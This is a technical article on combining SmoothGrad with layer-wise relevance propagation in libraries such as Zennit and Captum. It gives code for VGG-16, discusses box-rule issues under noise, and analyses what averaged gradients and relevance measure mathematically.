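Zennit's *Getting started* classes SmoothGrad as a method that is not propagation-based. Plain SmoothGrad uses a backward pass only to compute the ordinary derivatives of the class score at each noisy copy. It needs no rule for dividing relevance within a layer, and therefore no composite. It also needs no canonizer, since merging batch normalisation into a convolution leaves the function, and so its derivatives, unchanged. Anders and colleagues call SmoothGrad a black-box approach. The term is accurate in that the method ignores the layers, but it still needs gradients, which are rarely available for a model behind a web service.

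### SmoothGrad with a composite

With a composite, the SmoothGrad attributor averages modified gradients instead of ordinary ones:

1. On entering the `with` block, the attributor applies any canonizers and registers the composite's hooks on the model.
2. It draws the noisy copies of the input.
3. For each copy it runs a forward pass, during which the hooks record that copy's activations, and a modified backward pass, which returns that copy's relevance map.
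4. It averages the finished maps.
5. On leaving the block, it removes the hooks and restores the layers that the canonizers changed.

The hooks stay registered for the whole block but record new activations for each noisy copy, which matters because LRP rules depend on activations as well as weights. SmoothLRP averages complete relevance maps, each computed for a different noisy image, rather than running LRP once with averaged gradients or activations.

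The code below runs SmoothGrad, LRP and the two combined on VGG-16. It assumes `data` holds one normalised image of shape (1, 3, 224, 224). Class 282 is "tiger cat".

```python
import torch
from torchvision.models import vgg16, VGG16_Weights
from zennit.attribution import Gradient, SmoothGrad
from zennit.composites import EpsilonPlusFlat

model = vgg16(weights=VGG16_Weights.DEFAULT).eval()
cat = torch.eye(1000)[[282]]   # 1 for "tiger cat", 0 for the rest

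# Plain SmoothGrad: noisy copies, ordinary gradient
with SmoothGrad(model, noise_level=0.1, n_iter=20) as run:
    scores, smoothgrad_map = run(data, cat)

# Plain LRP: one image, modified gradient
with Gradient(model, EpsilonPlusFlat()) as run:
    scores, lrp_map = run(data, cat)

# SmoothLRP: noisy copies, modified gradient
with SmoothGrad(model, EpsilonPlusFlat(), noise_level=0.1, n_iter=20) as run:
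    scores, smoothlrp_map = run(data, cat)
```

The call to `eval()` switches off dropout, which would otherwise disable neurons at random and add a second source of noise to the average. VGG-16 with batch normalisation would also need a canonizer in the composite.

Integrated gradients combine with a composite in the same way, but occlusion does not. Occlusion slides a window over the image, replaces the pixels inside it, usually with zeros, and records how the class score changes. Because occlusion uses only forward passes and a composite alters only the backward pass, the composite has no effect on the result, as Anders and colleagues explain. Zennit's occlusion attributor accepts a composite but returns the same map as without one. Occlusion maps can still be averaged over noisy copies of the image, but this does not involve LRP.

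### EpsilonPlusFlat and EpsilonGammaBox

Two of Zennit's built-in composites follow the usual advice to assign different rules to layers at different depths. The table lists their assignments for an image classifier, with the default parameters.

| Layer | EpsilonPlusFlat | EpsilonGammaBox |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | Flat | Box, with bounds from the user |
| Other convolutions | Z-plus | Gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ |
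| Fully connected layers | Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ | Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ |
| ReLU and other activations | Pass relevance on unchanged | Pass relevance on unchanged |
| Average pooling and explicit sums | In proportion to each input | In proportion to each input |
| Max pooling | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient |

With $\varepsilon$ at one millionth, the epsilon rule is almost the same as the 0-rule. It prevents division by zero but hardly makes the map sparser or softens the jumps in the gradient. Those two effects require a larger $\varepsilon$.

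EpsilonGammaBox requires the lowest and highest possible input values after preprocessing, while EpsilonPlusFlat needs no information about the data. Zennit's *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* computes these values by normalising a black and a white pixel. For the usual ImageNet preprocessing, the bounds are −2.12 and 2.25 for red, −2.04 and 2.43 for green, and −1.80 and 2.64 for blue.

### The unperturbed first copy

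Let $R(x)$ be the map for a single input, with or without a composite. Because Zennit's first sample is the original image, the SmoothGrad attributor returns

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[R(x) + \sum_{k=2}^{n} R(x + \varepsilon_k)\Big].$$

The plain map therefore has a weight of 5 percent at the default of $n = 20$, and 20 percent at $n = 5$. This usually makes little difference, but it can matter where the plain map has an extreme value. If a pixel scores 20 on the original image and averages 1 over the noisy copies, the result at $n = 20$ is 1.95, almost double the noisy average.

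Comparing two runs with different random seeds will not reveal that the average includes the original input, because both runs include it. Multiplying the result by $n$, subtracting the plain map and dividing by $n - 1$ gives the average without the original.

### Output relevance

The argument `cat` in the code is the output relevance, the values from which the backward pass starts. It is a constant one-hot vector, with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others, so every noisy copy of the input starts with the same relevance. Zennit also accepts a function of the model's output, such as `lambda out: out * cat`, which starts each copy with its own score for "tiger cat", as in the original definition of LRP.

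For one image, starting LRP from the class score instead of a constant only rescales the map, because the rules divide relevance in fixed proportions. When maps are averaged over noisy copies, it also changes the weight of each copy. Suppose one copy has a score of 10 and LRP splits its relevance between two pixels as 80 and 20 percent, while another has a score of 2 and a split of 20 and 80 percent. With a constant output relevance of 1, each pixel averages 0.5. With scores, the averages are 4.2 and 1.8, so the first pixel gets 70 percent of the total. A copy with a negative score enters the average with its signs reversed.

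If the rules conserve relevance, the score-weighted map sums to the average score over the copies, and the constant version sums to 1. Score weighting reduces the influence of copies where noise has destroyed the evidence for the class, but it also mixes changes in confidence with changes in where the relevance lies. For plain SmoothGrad, the constant is right because Smilkov and colleagues define the method as an unweighted average of gradients.

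Leaving the argument out is riskier, because Zennit then uses the model's whole output as the output relevance. The map therefore covers all 1,000 classes, each in proportion to its score. Without a composite, each noisy copy contributes $\sum_c f_c \nabla f_c$, where $f_c$ is the score of class $c$. This is the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c f_c^2$, so it does not explain any particular class.

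### Signs and colours

For SmoothGrad, Zennit's image tutorial sums absolute values over the colour channels and uses a colour scale that starts at zero. For LRP, it sums signed values and uses a scale centred on zero, with warm colours for positive relevance and blue for negative. The plots differ because a derivative's sign depends on context, whereas negative relevance is evidence against the class.

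When SmoothGrad and SmoothLRP heatmaps appear side by side, some of the difference between them comes from how they are plotted. SmoothLRP maps show relevance, so the LRP plotting convention suits them. Comparing SmoothLRP with plain LRP is also simpler than comparing it with SmoothGrad, because SmoothLRP and LRP maps can share a colour scale.

The tutorial's heatmaps cannot be used to judge the quality of either method, because its code does not load trained weights by default. The heatmaps show what randomly initialised networks respond to in a photograph of a lighthouse.

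### Noisy copies and the box rule

EpsilonGammaBox may have a problem with noise. The reasoning below is based on the box rule's formula, not on experiments.

For an input $a$ with bounds $l$ and $h$ and weight $w$, the box rule's contribution is $w(a - l)$ if the weight is positive and $|w|(h - a)$ if it is negative. Both are nonnegative when $a$ lies between the bounds. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some values in the noisy copies fall outside this range. A black or white pixel does so in half of the copies. If pixel values were spread evenly over the range, noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the range would push about 8 percent of them outside it.

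Suppose a neuron has weights (3, −1), inputs (2, 3) and bounds 0 and 3. Its contributions are 6 and 0, so the first input gets all the relevance. If noise raises the second input to 3.3, the contributions become 6 and −0.3, and the shares become 1.05 and −0.05. The second input's relevance is negative only because noise pushed it above the upper bound, which real pixels cannot exceed.

The rule divides by the sum of the contributions, so errors would be much larger if the contributions nearly cancelled, but for most neurons this cannot happen. The denominator equals the neuron's weighted sum, without the bias, minus $m$, the lowest weighted sum possible within the bounds. A neuron receives relevance only if it is on, meaning its weighted sum exceeds $-b$, where $b$ is the bias. The denominator is therefore greater than $-(m + b)$, which is positive for any neuron that would be off at its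 least favourable allowed input. Only a neuron that is on for every allowed image can have a denominator near zero, so small sign errors should be much more common than exploding values.

The simplest remedy is to widen the bounds. Moving each bound outwards by three standard deviations keeps all but 0.13 percent of the values of a black or white pixel inside. At a noise level of 10 percent, this makes the range 1.6 times as wide. However, wider bounds make the rule less sensitive to the image. In the example, the new bounds of −0.9 and 3.9 change the shares for the clean inputs (2, 3) from 1 and 0 to 0.91 and 0.09. As the bounds kept widening, the shares would come to depend only on the absolute sizes of the weights. In *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, a bug discussion on GitHub, Zennit's developer warns of numerical instability when the lower bound is far below the data's real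 minimum. Several of Zennit's examples use −3 and 3, which are wider than the real limits for ImageNet but not wide enough for noise. With a standard deviation of 0.476, a fully blue value of 2.64 still exceeds 3 in 22 percent of copies.

Clipping the noisy copies to the real bounds keeps every contribution non-negative without changing the rule. But the noise near the bounds then no longer averages zero. A black pixel can only get brighter, by 0.4 standard deviations on average, or 4 percent of the range at a noise level of 10 percent. Because the SmoothGrad attributor adds the noise internally, clipping takes a short loop around the gradient attributor:

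```python
from zennit.composites import EpsilonGammaBox

# low, high: bounds per colour channel, shape (1, 3, 1, 1)
sigma = 0.1 * (data.max() - data.min())
total = torch.zeros_like(data)
with Gradient(model, EpsilonGammaBox(low=low, high=high)) as run:
    for _ in range(50):
        noisy = data + sigma * torch.randn_like(data)
        noisy = torch.minimum(torch.maximum(noisy, low), high)
        total += run(noisy, cat)[1]
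smoothlrp_map = total / 50
```

This loop also leaves out the unperturbed image, so every map in the average comes from a noisy copy.

The flat rule avoids the problem because its shares depend on neither pixel values nor bounds. A user can choose EpsilonPlusFlat, or keep the gamma rule and replace only the first layer's rule in EpsilonGammaBox. However, the flat rule has lower resolution. The w² rule does not depend on pixel values either, but it retains the pattern of the weights. The flat rule is a better choice than clipping unless pixel-level detail matters, in which case clipping is better.

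### Exploding relevance in residual networks

The same GitHub discussion describes a more serious failure in which a few spots in a ResNet50 heatmap hold almost all the relevance. The participants traced it partly to the gamma rule, which enlarges positive weights. In a plain ReLU network, only neurons with positive sums pass on relevance, and enlarging the positive weights moves their sums away from zero. In a residual network, a skip connection joins a branch before the ReLU, so a neuron in the branch can have a negative sum and still receive relevance. Enlarging the positive weights then moves the sum towards zero, and dividing by it inflates the relevance. One participant proposed a symmetric rule that favours negative contributions when the sum is negative, and in a small experiment the total relevance stayed bounded. Zennit's current gamma rule is a generalised version that accepts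 negative inputs.

Averaging offers little protection against such failures. If relevance in one of 20 copies is 1,000 times its usual size, that copy supplies about 98 percent of the average. A loop like the one above makes this easy to detect. With constant output relevance and the biases excluded, each copy's map should sum to about 1. A copy may have failed if its absolute values sum to much more than those of the other copies.

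### Captum, iNNvestigate and Julia-XAI

Captum's noise wrapper is a class called NoiseTunnel. `NoiseTunnel(Saliency(model, ...))` smooths gradients and `NoiseTunnel(LRP(model))` smooths relevance. It can also wrap methods that don't use gradients, such as occlusion. The Saliency class returns absolute values unless the user sets `abs=False`, so signed SmoothGrad needs that setting.

Captum's SmoothLRP differs from Zennit's in several ways. It adds noise to every copy of the input, including the first. Its LRP code multiplies each copy's map by that copy's score, so the average is weighted by score, although the documentation in the same file describes maps that sum to 1. By default, Captum applies the epsilon rule to every convolutional, fully connected, pooling and batch normalisation layer, so a user who wants the equivalent of EpsilonPlusFlat has to attach a rule to each layer by hand.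 Anders and colleagues criticise the amount of work this takes.

Using Captum's NoiseTunnel with its LRP class can also discard custom rules, because the LRP class deletes all attached rules at the end of each call. By default, NoiseTunnel processes all copies in one call, so the custom rules apply to every copy. But if the user sets `nt_samples_batch_size` to save memory, NoiseTunnel makes one call per batch, and LRP silently falls back on the epsilon rule from the second batch on. With 20 copies in batches of five, only the first five would use the custom rules. This conclusion comes from reading the code of both classes. A safe alternative is to write the loop by hand and reattach the rules before each call.

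iNNvestigate, a library for Keras models, calls its attribution methods analyzers and creates them by name. It has a Gaussian smoothing wrapper that can take an LRP analyzer as well as a gradient one, and its "preset A flat" assigns the same main rules as EpsilonPlusFlat. By default it explains the output neuron with the largest activation, so, as with MONAI, the user should fix the class, here by giving the neuron's index. Anders and colleagues consider it easy to apply to existing Keras models but hard to extend with new rules or combinations of rules.

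Julia-XAI's *Analyzer augmentations* describes a design similar to Captum's for the Julia language. Its NoiseAugmentation wrapper accepts any analyzer, and LRP is a named example. Wrapping the gradient gives ordinary SmoothGrad.

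## Theory: what the averaged gradient measures

With unlimited noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad returns the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. This result doesn't show whether the blurred version is the right thing to explain.

### The smoothed function

The smoothed function is the class score averaged over Gaussian noise around the input:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

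Moving $x$ a little moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the change in the average score is the average of the changes in the copies' scores. Differentiation and averaging can therefore swap places:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected SmoothGrad map. The identity still holds for a ReLU network, which has no derivative where a ReLU switches, because the score is continuous there and random noise lands exactly on such a point with probability zero. It fails for functions that jump. For example, a step function that rises from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$ has a slope of zero everywhere else, so SmoothGrad's average is zero even though the smoothed function rises through the step.

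In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024), Zhou, Ma and colleagues derive SmoothGrad from this identity and prove that the finite average is an unbiased estimate that converges as the number of copies grows. In their account, the smoothing kernel (here the Gaussian) determines the limit, and the sampling determines how fast the average converges to it. Later methods such as AdaptGrad and SmoothDiff change how the noise is drawn or how the average is computed. The identity concerns gradients, so averages of LRP relevance need a separate analysis.

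### Smoothing and sampling error

A function of one variable shows the two effects separately. Let $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$, a straight line with a small, rapid ripple. The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.1, but the derivative, $1 + 5\cos(50x)$, swings between −4 and 6. Averaging a cosine over Gaussian noise shrinks it by a fixed factor, so the expected derivative is

$$f_\sigma'(x) = 1 + 5\,e^{-1250\sigma^2}\cos(50x).$$

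At $\sigma = 0.05$ the factor is 0.044, and the expected derivative stays within 0.22 of 1. A run with 20 copies is much less accurate, because the derivatives at the noisy copies have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so their average has a standard error of $3.5/\sqrt{20}$, or roughly 0.8. The table gives both quantities for several noise scales, with the standard error as a root mean square over $x$.

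| Standard deviation of the noise | Range of the expected derivative | Standard error, 20 copies | Standard error, 2,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 to 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −3.41 to 5.41 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | −2.03 to 4.03 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 to 1.22 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.08 |

More copies reduce the sampling error but do not change the range in the second column. More noise narrows that range but increases the sampling error until the copies cover the whole ripple. A speckled SmoothGrad map may therefore need more noise, more copies or both. Rerunning it with a new random seed shows which, because sampling error changes between runs and the remaining ripple does not.

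### Signed, absolute and squared averages

The swap works because differentiation and averaging are both linear. The absolute value is not linear, so averaging absolute derivatives does not give the gradient of $f_\sigma$. In the ripple example with $\sigma = 0.05$, the average absolute derivative is about 3.2 and the average squared derivative is about 13.5. Both values come mostly from the ripple, which the signed average nearly removes.

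With more than one input, the averaged absolute values may not be the gradient of any function. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$ and the absolute map is $(|x_2|, |x_1|)$. In the gradient of a smooth function, the first component must change with $x_2$ at the same rate as the second changes with $x_1$. Where $x_1$ is positive and $x_2$ is negative, these rates are −1 and +1 for the absolute map. Averaging over noise brings both closer to zero, but they still have opposite signs, so the averaged map is not a gradient.

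*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) shows that the signed average is also linear in the function. The expected map for the "cat" score minus the "dog" score is therefore the "cat" map minus the "dog" map, which is not true of absolute averages.

But averaging signed gradients can miss pixels that affect the score. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* points out that, under symmetric noise, the average depends only on the part of the function that is antisymmetric around the input. Suppose a pixel already has the value that maximises the score, as with $f(x) = -x^2$ at $x = 0$. Any change lowers the score, but the slopes on the two sides cancel, so SmoothGrad gives the pixel zero. The average squared derivative is $4\sigma^2$, so SmoothGrad-squared detects the pixel.

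For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues take the absolute value of the finished average. The result still estimates the magnitude of the gradient of $f_\sigma$, but it is biased upward when few noisy copies are averaged. If a pixel's expected derivative is zero, its sampled average is still slightly positive or negative, and the absolute value averages about 0.8 standard errors. Irrelevant pixels therefore look brighter where the gradient fluctuates strongly than where it is steady.

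### Stein's identity

The gradient of the smoothed function can also be written without any derivatives of the network. Let $\varphi_\sigma$ be the Gaussian density and write the average as an integral over noisy inputs $u = x + \varepsilon$:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \int f(u)\,\varphi_\sigma(u - x)\,du.$$

Now $x$ appears only in the density. Differentiating the density with respect to $x$ multiplies it by $(u - x)/\sigma^2$, which is $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$, so

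$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, f(x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

Stein's identity expresses the averaged gradient in terms of each noisy copy's score, weighted by the noise that produced the copy. If scores tend to be higher when the noise brightens a pixel, that pixel gets a positive value.

The formula needs only the network's outputs, so it would work for a model behind a web service, but it is a very inefficient way to explain an image. For a linear model with $d$ equal weights $w$, the gradient is the same at every input, so SmoothGrad is exact after one noisy copy. In the output-only estimate, noise in all the other pixels also changes the score, and the standard error of each entry after $n$ copies is $w\sqrt{(d+1)/n}$. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, reducing this error to the size of the weight takes about 150,000 copies.

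Stein's identity also gives the right answer for the step function. At the step, with $\sigma = 0.05$, the noise-weighted average is 8, the slope of the smoothed step, whereas the average of the gradients is 0.

### The link to LIME

LIME explains a prediction by perturbing the input, recording the model's outputs and fitting a simple model to them. Agarwal and colleagues study C-LIME, a variant for continuous inputs that adds Gaussian noise to copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, and fits an ordinary linear model with every copy weighted equally. They prove that the linear model's expected coefficients equal the expected SmoothGrad map.

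In one dimension, the slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. Here the variance is $\sigma^2$, and because the noise has mean zero, the covariance is $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]$. The slope is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]/\sigma^2$, the right-hand side of Stein's identity. With many inputs and independent noise, the same calculation applies to each input.

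So the expected SmoothGrad map gives the weights of the linear model that best predicts the network's scores on noisy copies, in the sense of least squared error. This gives the averaged gradient a clear meaning, and it also suggests a check that a heatmap does not provide. The share of the variance in the scores that the linear model explains is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\lVert \nabla f_\sigma(x) \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Var} f(x + \varepsilon)}.$$

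In the ripple example with $\sigma = 0.05$, the averaged slope of roughly 1 gives the best linear fit, but that fit explains about a third of the variation in the output. The rest comes from the ripple, which a line cannot fit.

The equivalence does not hold for every function, although Agarwal and colleagues state that it does. For the step function, C-LIME gives the slope of 8 and SmoothGrad gives zero. This matters for decision trees, whose outputs change only in jumps. C-LIME also leaves out several features of ordinary LIME, which weights copies by their distance from the input, groups feature values into bins by default and can restrict the explanation to a few features. Adding a penalty on squared weights changes little, because with equal noise in every input it shrinks all the weights by the same factor and preserves their order.

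### Robustness and sample size

Agarwal and colleagues also present a theorem that limits how quickly the expected map changes as the input changes. If no gradient of the network is longer than $G$, the theorem limits the change in the map to $G/(2\sigma)$ times the distance between two inputs. This constant is too small, as $f(x) = |x|$ shows. There, $G$ is 1 and the smoothed slope changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ at zero, faster than the theorem's $0.5/\sigma$. The proof mistakenly treats the integral of the absolute difference between two densities as their total variation distance, which is half that integral. Applying Stein's identity to the gradient gives a correct limit of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,G/\sigma$, or about $0.80\,G/\sigma$.

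After the correction, the theorem still implies that more noise makes the expected map more robust, but the guarantee is weak for images. Two maps can never differ by more than $2G$, and the theorem gives a tighter bound only when the inputs are less than about $2.5\sigma$ apart. With pixels from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour photograph by a sixth of a grey level reaches that distance. SmoothGrad maps may be stable under larger changes, but this theorem does not show it.

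The sample-size results favour SmoothGrad over C-LIME. The expected squared length of SmoothGrad's sampling error is at most $G^2/n$, whatever the number of inputs. The theorem's bound on $n$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while the bound for C-LIME grows at least linearly. Fitting C-LIME to the photograph takes at least 150,529 copies, because the fit has to determine 150,528 weights and an intercept.

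An error that is small relative to $G$ can still be large relative to the map. In the ripple example, $G$ is 6 but the averaged slope is about 1.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their theory on networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons, trained on a simulated dataset with two features, a bankruptcy dataset with 15 and an online shopping dataset with 11. The SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations became nearly identical with about 100 noisy copies of an input, far fewer than the theorems require. On the bankruptcy data, they converged more slowly when the noise was greater or the model was less accurate. These experiments support the equivalence, but their inputs have about ten thousand times fewer dimensions than a photograph, so the figure of 100 does not carry over to images.

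### The higher-derivative expansion

Seo and colleagues dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. They expand the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around the original input and then average. Odd powers of the noise cancel because the noise is symmetric, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla f(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta \nabla f(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\,\Delta^2 \nabla f(x) + \dots$$

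where $\Delta$ adds up the second derivatives over all input values. Their theorem stops the series at a finite order and bounds the remainder. They find no term in it that corresponds to smoothing, only the raw gradient plus higher derivatives, and conclude that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth.

The formula is correct for a sufficiently smooth function, but the conclusion does not follow, because the higher derivatives together produce the smoothing. For the ripple function at $x = 0$ with $\sigma = 0.05$, the series starts at the raw derivative, 6. Adding one term at a time gives −9.6, 14.8, −10.6 and 9.2, and the sums eventually converge to 1.22, the derivative of the smoothed function. The early terms make the estimate worse because a few derivatives at one point give little information about a function that oscillates several times within the range of the noise.

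Their result does show that SmoothGrad combines the gradient at $x$ with information about how the function bends nearby, so it is not simply a cleaner measurement of that gradient. The expansion for VarGrad contains no first derivative, so changing the linear term in the ripple function from $x$ to $7x$ would raise the derivative by 6 everywhere and leave VarGrad at about 12.5.

The expansion is of little use for ReLU networks. Within one linear region, every derivative beyond the first is zero, so the series reduces to the raw gradient. That is correct only if all the noisy copies stay in the original's region. If some cross a switching point, the assumption of smooth derivatives fails and the series leaves out the effect of the noise. In the earlier two-ReLU example, the slope is +1 at $x = 0.005$, so the series gives +1 for any amount of noise. With $\sigma = 0.01$, 38 percent of copies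 fall where the slope is +1, 31 percent where it is −1 and 31 percent where it is 0, so the average is +0.07.

Image networks are almost certainly in this situation at the usual noise levels, because Smilkov and colleagues saw a pixel's derivatives change markedly even with imperceptible noise.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, and reply that networks can approximate any smooth function. But two functions with similar outputs can have very different derivatives. The ripple function stays within 0.1 of the line $f(x) = x$, yet its derivative differs from the line's by up to 5. The expansion suits networks with smooth activation functions better, though the remainder can still be large.

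They also conjecture that higher derivatives are related to good explanations, which might account for the appeal of SmoothGrad heatmaps. They did not test this because computing the terms is impractical. For a photograph with 150,528 input values, the $\sigma^2$ term alone involves about 23 billion third derivatives.

### Which variations the noise removes

Spectral analysis describes smoothing in terms of frequency, or how rapidly the score varies as an input value changes. A ripple $a\sin(\omega x)$ in the score contributes up to $a\omega$ to the gradient, so differentiation amplifies rapid ripples. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies this contribution by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, which suppresses rapid ripples. For ripples of equal height, the contribution to the averaged gradient is largest at $\omega = 1/\sigma$. SmoothGrad therefore responds most strongly to variations on roughly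 the scale of the noise, and changing $\sigma$ can reverse the ranking of two pixels.

Suppose the score is $0.1\sin(50x_1) + 0.1\sin(20x_2)$ and both pixels are zero. The raw gradient is 5 for the first pixel and 2 for the second. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the expected SmoothGrad values are 0.22 and 1.21. Both rankings are correct, since the first pixel matters more for tiny changes and the second for changes about as large as the noise.

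*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* makes a similar argument for SmoothGrad-squared, using a formula in which noise also suppresses rapid ripples. The formula fails in this example, where the squared derivative of the first ripple averages 12.5 even with much stronger noise, because squaring prevents the positive and negative slopes from cancelling. The derivation multiplies the spectra of the gradient and the noise where a convolution is required. The filtering account therefore holds for signed SmoothGrad but not for the squared version.

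### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues use the spectral view to criticise smoothing. They treat a smoothed heatmap as an explanation of a surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for the network. They define the explanation gap as the squared length of the difference between the network's gradient and the surrogate's, summed over the data. The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

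The surrogate is unknown for many methods, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy, the absolute difference in expected frequency between the smoothed and raw heatmaps. Expected frequency is higher when values alternate rapidly between neighbouring pixels. The table gives this difference averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, softplus is a smooth substitute for ReLU, and ViT-B16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

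| Network | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network with ReLU, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| The same design with softplus, Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B16, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by about a quarter for the small ReLU network, but hardly at all for the transformer. Transformers trained on Imagenette with ReLU and with GELU, a smoother activation function, both had a gap of 0.000, which suggests that the transformer architecture matters more than the activation. Training with softplus instead of ReLU nearly halved the expected frequency of the raw gradient, with no gap, since the gradient still describes the network itself. But this produces a different network, so it does not help explain an existing model, and accuracy was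 lower when training continued to a plateau.

The proxy can miss large differences because it compares one number per map and ignores where the bright pixels are. Shifting a heatmap sideways and wrapping it around at the edges would highlight the wrong part of the image but leave the gap at zero. The transformer's result therefore shows that SmoothGrad barely changed how grainy the maps were, but it may still have highlighted different pixels.

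SmoothGrad does not need the proxy because its surrogate is exactly $f_\sigma$. With enough copies, the distance between the raw and smoothed maps measures the gap directly. Ye and Farnia (2024) call this distance fidelity error in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*. They prove an upper bound on it proportional to $\sigma$, and the measured error also rose with $\sigma$ on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

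### Surrogate or meaningful average

Smilkov and colleagues regard the local average as an improvement on the raw gradient, while Mehrpanah and colleagues regard its departure from the raw gradient as a loss of faithfulness. Both describe the gradient of $f_\sigma$, but they disagree about whether the raw gradient is the right standard. The explanation gap cannot settle this because it measures distance from the raw gradient, so using it as a test of faithfulness already takes the raw gradient to be correct.

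At $x = 0$, the ripple function has a raw slope of 6 and a smoothed slope (with $\sigma = 0.05$) of 1.22.

| Change in $x$ | Actual change in output | Predicted by the raw gradient | Predicted by the smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 0.146 | 1.200 | 0.244 |

The raw gradient is much better for the small change and the smoothed gradient for the large one. Averaging removes some of the information about which imperceptible changes would alter a prediction, but a single gradient can be badly misleading about visible changes.

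The argument for averaging is weaker for images than this example suggests. Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently, whereas real photographs vary in lighting, position and shape. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* lists this mismatch with real inputs as a limitation. A SmoothGrad map summarises the network's behaviour on noisy copies of an image, which may differ from its behaviour on other photographs of the same object.

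Averaging may also help when the aim is to learn about the data rather than one network. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50 networks, each on a separate set of 500,000 ImageNet images, and compared their maps for the same test images. Smoothing with a noise level of 15 percent and 100 copies raised the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map from 0.061 to 0.122, measured as shared pixels divided by all pixels in either set. The number of shared pixels rose from roughly 57 to 109. Smoothing therefore removed some of what was specific to each network, but most of the top pixels still differed.

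They also proved that the expected distance between maps from different training sets approaches zero as the noise increases. This is weaker evidence, because the proof assumes that the network's inputs, and therefore its scores, are bounded. By Stein's identity, the smoothed gradient of a bounded score shrinks towards zero as $\sigma$ grows, so the distance between two maps shrinks even if they highlight different pixels. The overlap of top pixels is a better test because it does not depend on the size of the values.

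Ye and Farnia conclude that debugging calls for fidelity to the particular network, while discovering patterns in the data calls for stability across networks. This division is sensible, but debugging can also concern visible changes, whose effects the smoothed gradient may predict better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method makes assumptions and asks researchers to report the perturbation distribution with their results. For SmoothGrad, that includes $\sigma$, because each value of $\sigma$ defines a different function to explain.

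## Theory: what averaging does to LRP relevance

Averaging gradients over noisy inputs gives the gradient of the smoothed score. Averaged LRP relevance has no equally simple meaning, because most LRP rules do not compute the derivative of any function. Theory still gives the sum of the averaged map when the rules conserve relevance, the exact map under the 0-rule, and limits on how fast the average converges as the number of noisy copies grows.

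### The sum of the averaged map

If the LRP rules conserve relevance, the averaged map sums to 1 when every noisy copy starts with an output relevance of 1, and to the copies' mean score when each starts with its own score. That mean estimates the smoothed score $f_\sigma(x)$, not the original image's score $f(x)$. If the original image scores 10 and the noisy copies average 6, the map sums to 6, which leaves 4 of the original score unexplained.

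According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), only the gamma and alpha-beta rules among the modified LRP rules are guaranteed to conserve relevance. The alpha-beta rule has an exception, however. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a neuron whose contributions are all positive passes on twice its relevance, because it has no negative contributions to balance them. The epsilon rule loses a different amount of relevance for each noisy copy of the input, so the total of the averaged map is unknown in advance. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, for example, a neuron passes on 80 percent of its relevance when its weighted sum is 1, but only 50 percent if noise lowers that sum to 0.25.

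Individual values can also be large even when their total is fixed. Suppose the last layer uses the 0-rule, or the epsilon rule with a tiny $\varepsilon$, and the class score has two contributions. In 19 copies they are 6 and −2, for a score of 4. In the twentieth, where noise has weakened the evidence, they are 3 and −2.99, for a score of 0.01.

| Starting relevance | Map of a typical copy | Map of the weak copy | Average of 20 copies |
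|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | (300, −299) | (16.4, −15.4) |
| The copy's own score | (6, −2) | (3, −2.99) | (5.85, −2.05) |

Both averages have the correct sum, but with a constant start the weak copy dominates the average, because dividing by its near-zero score inflates its map. Starting from the score cancels that division, so it is safer when some noisy copies have scores near zero.

### Averaging gradient times input

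When every layer of a bias-free ReLU network uses the 0-rule, LRP equals gradient times input, and its average over noisy inputs has an exact formula. The formula is derived here from Stein's identity and is not a result reported in a paper.

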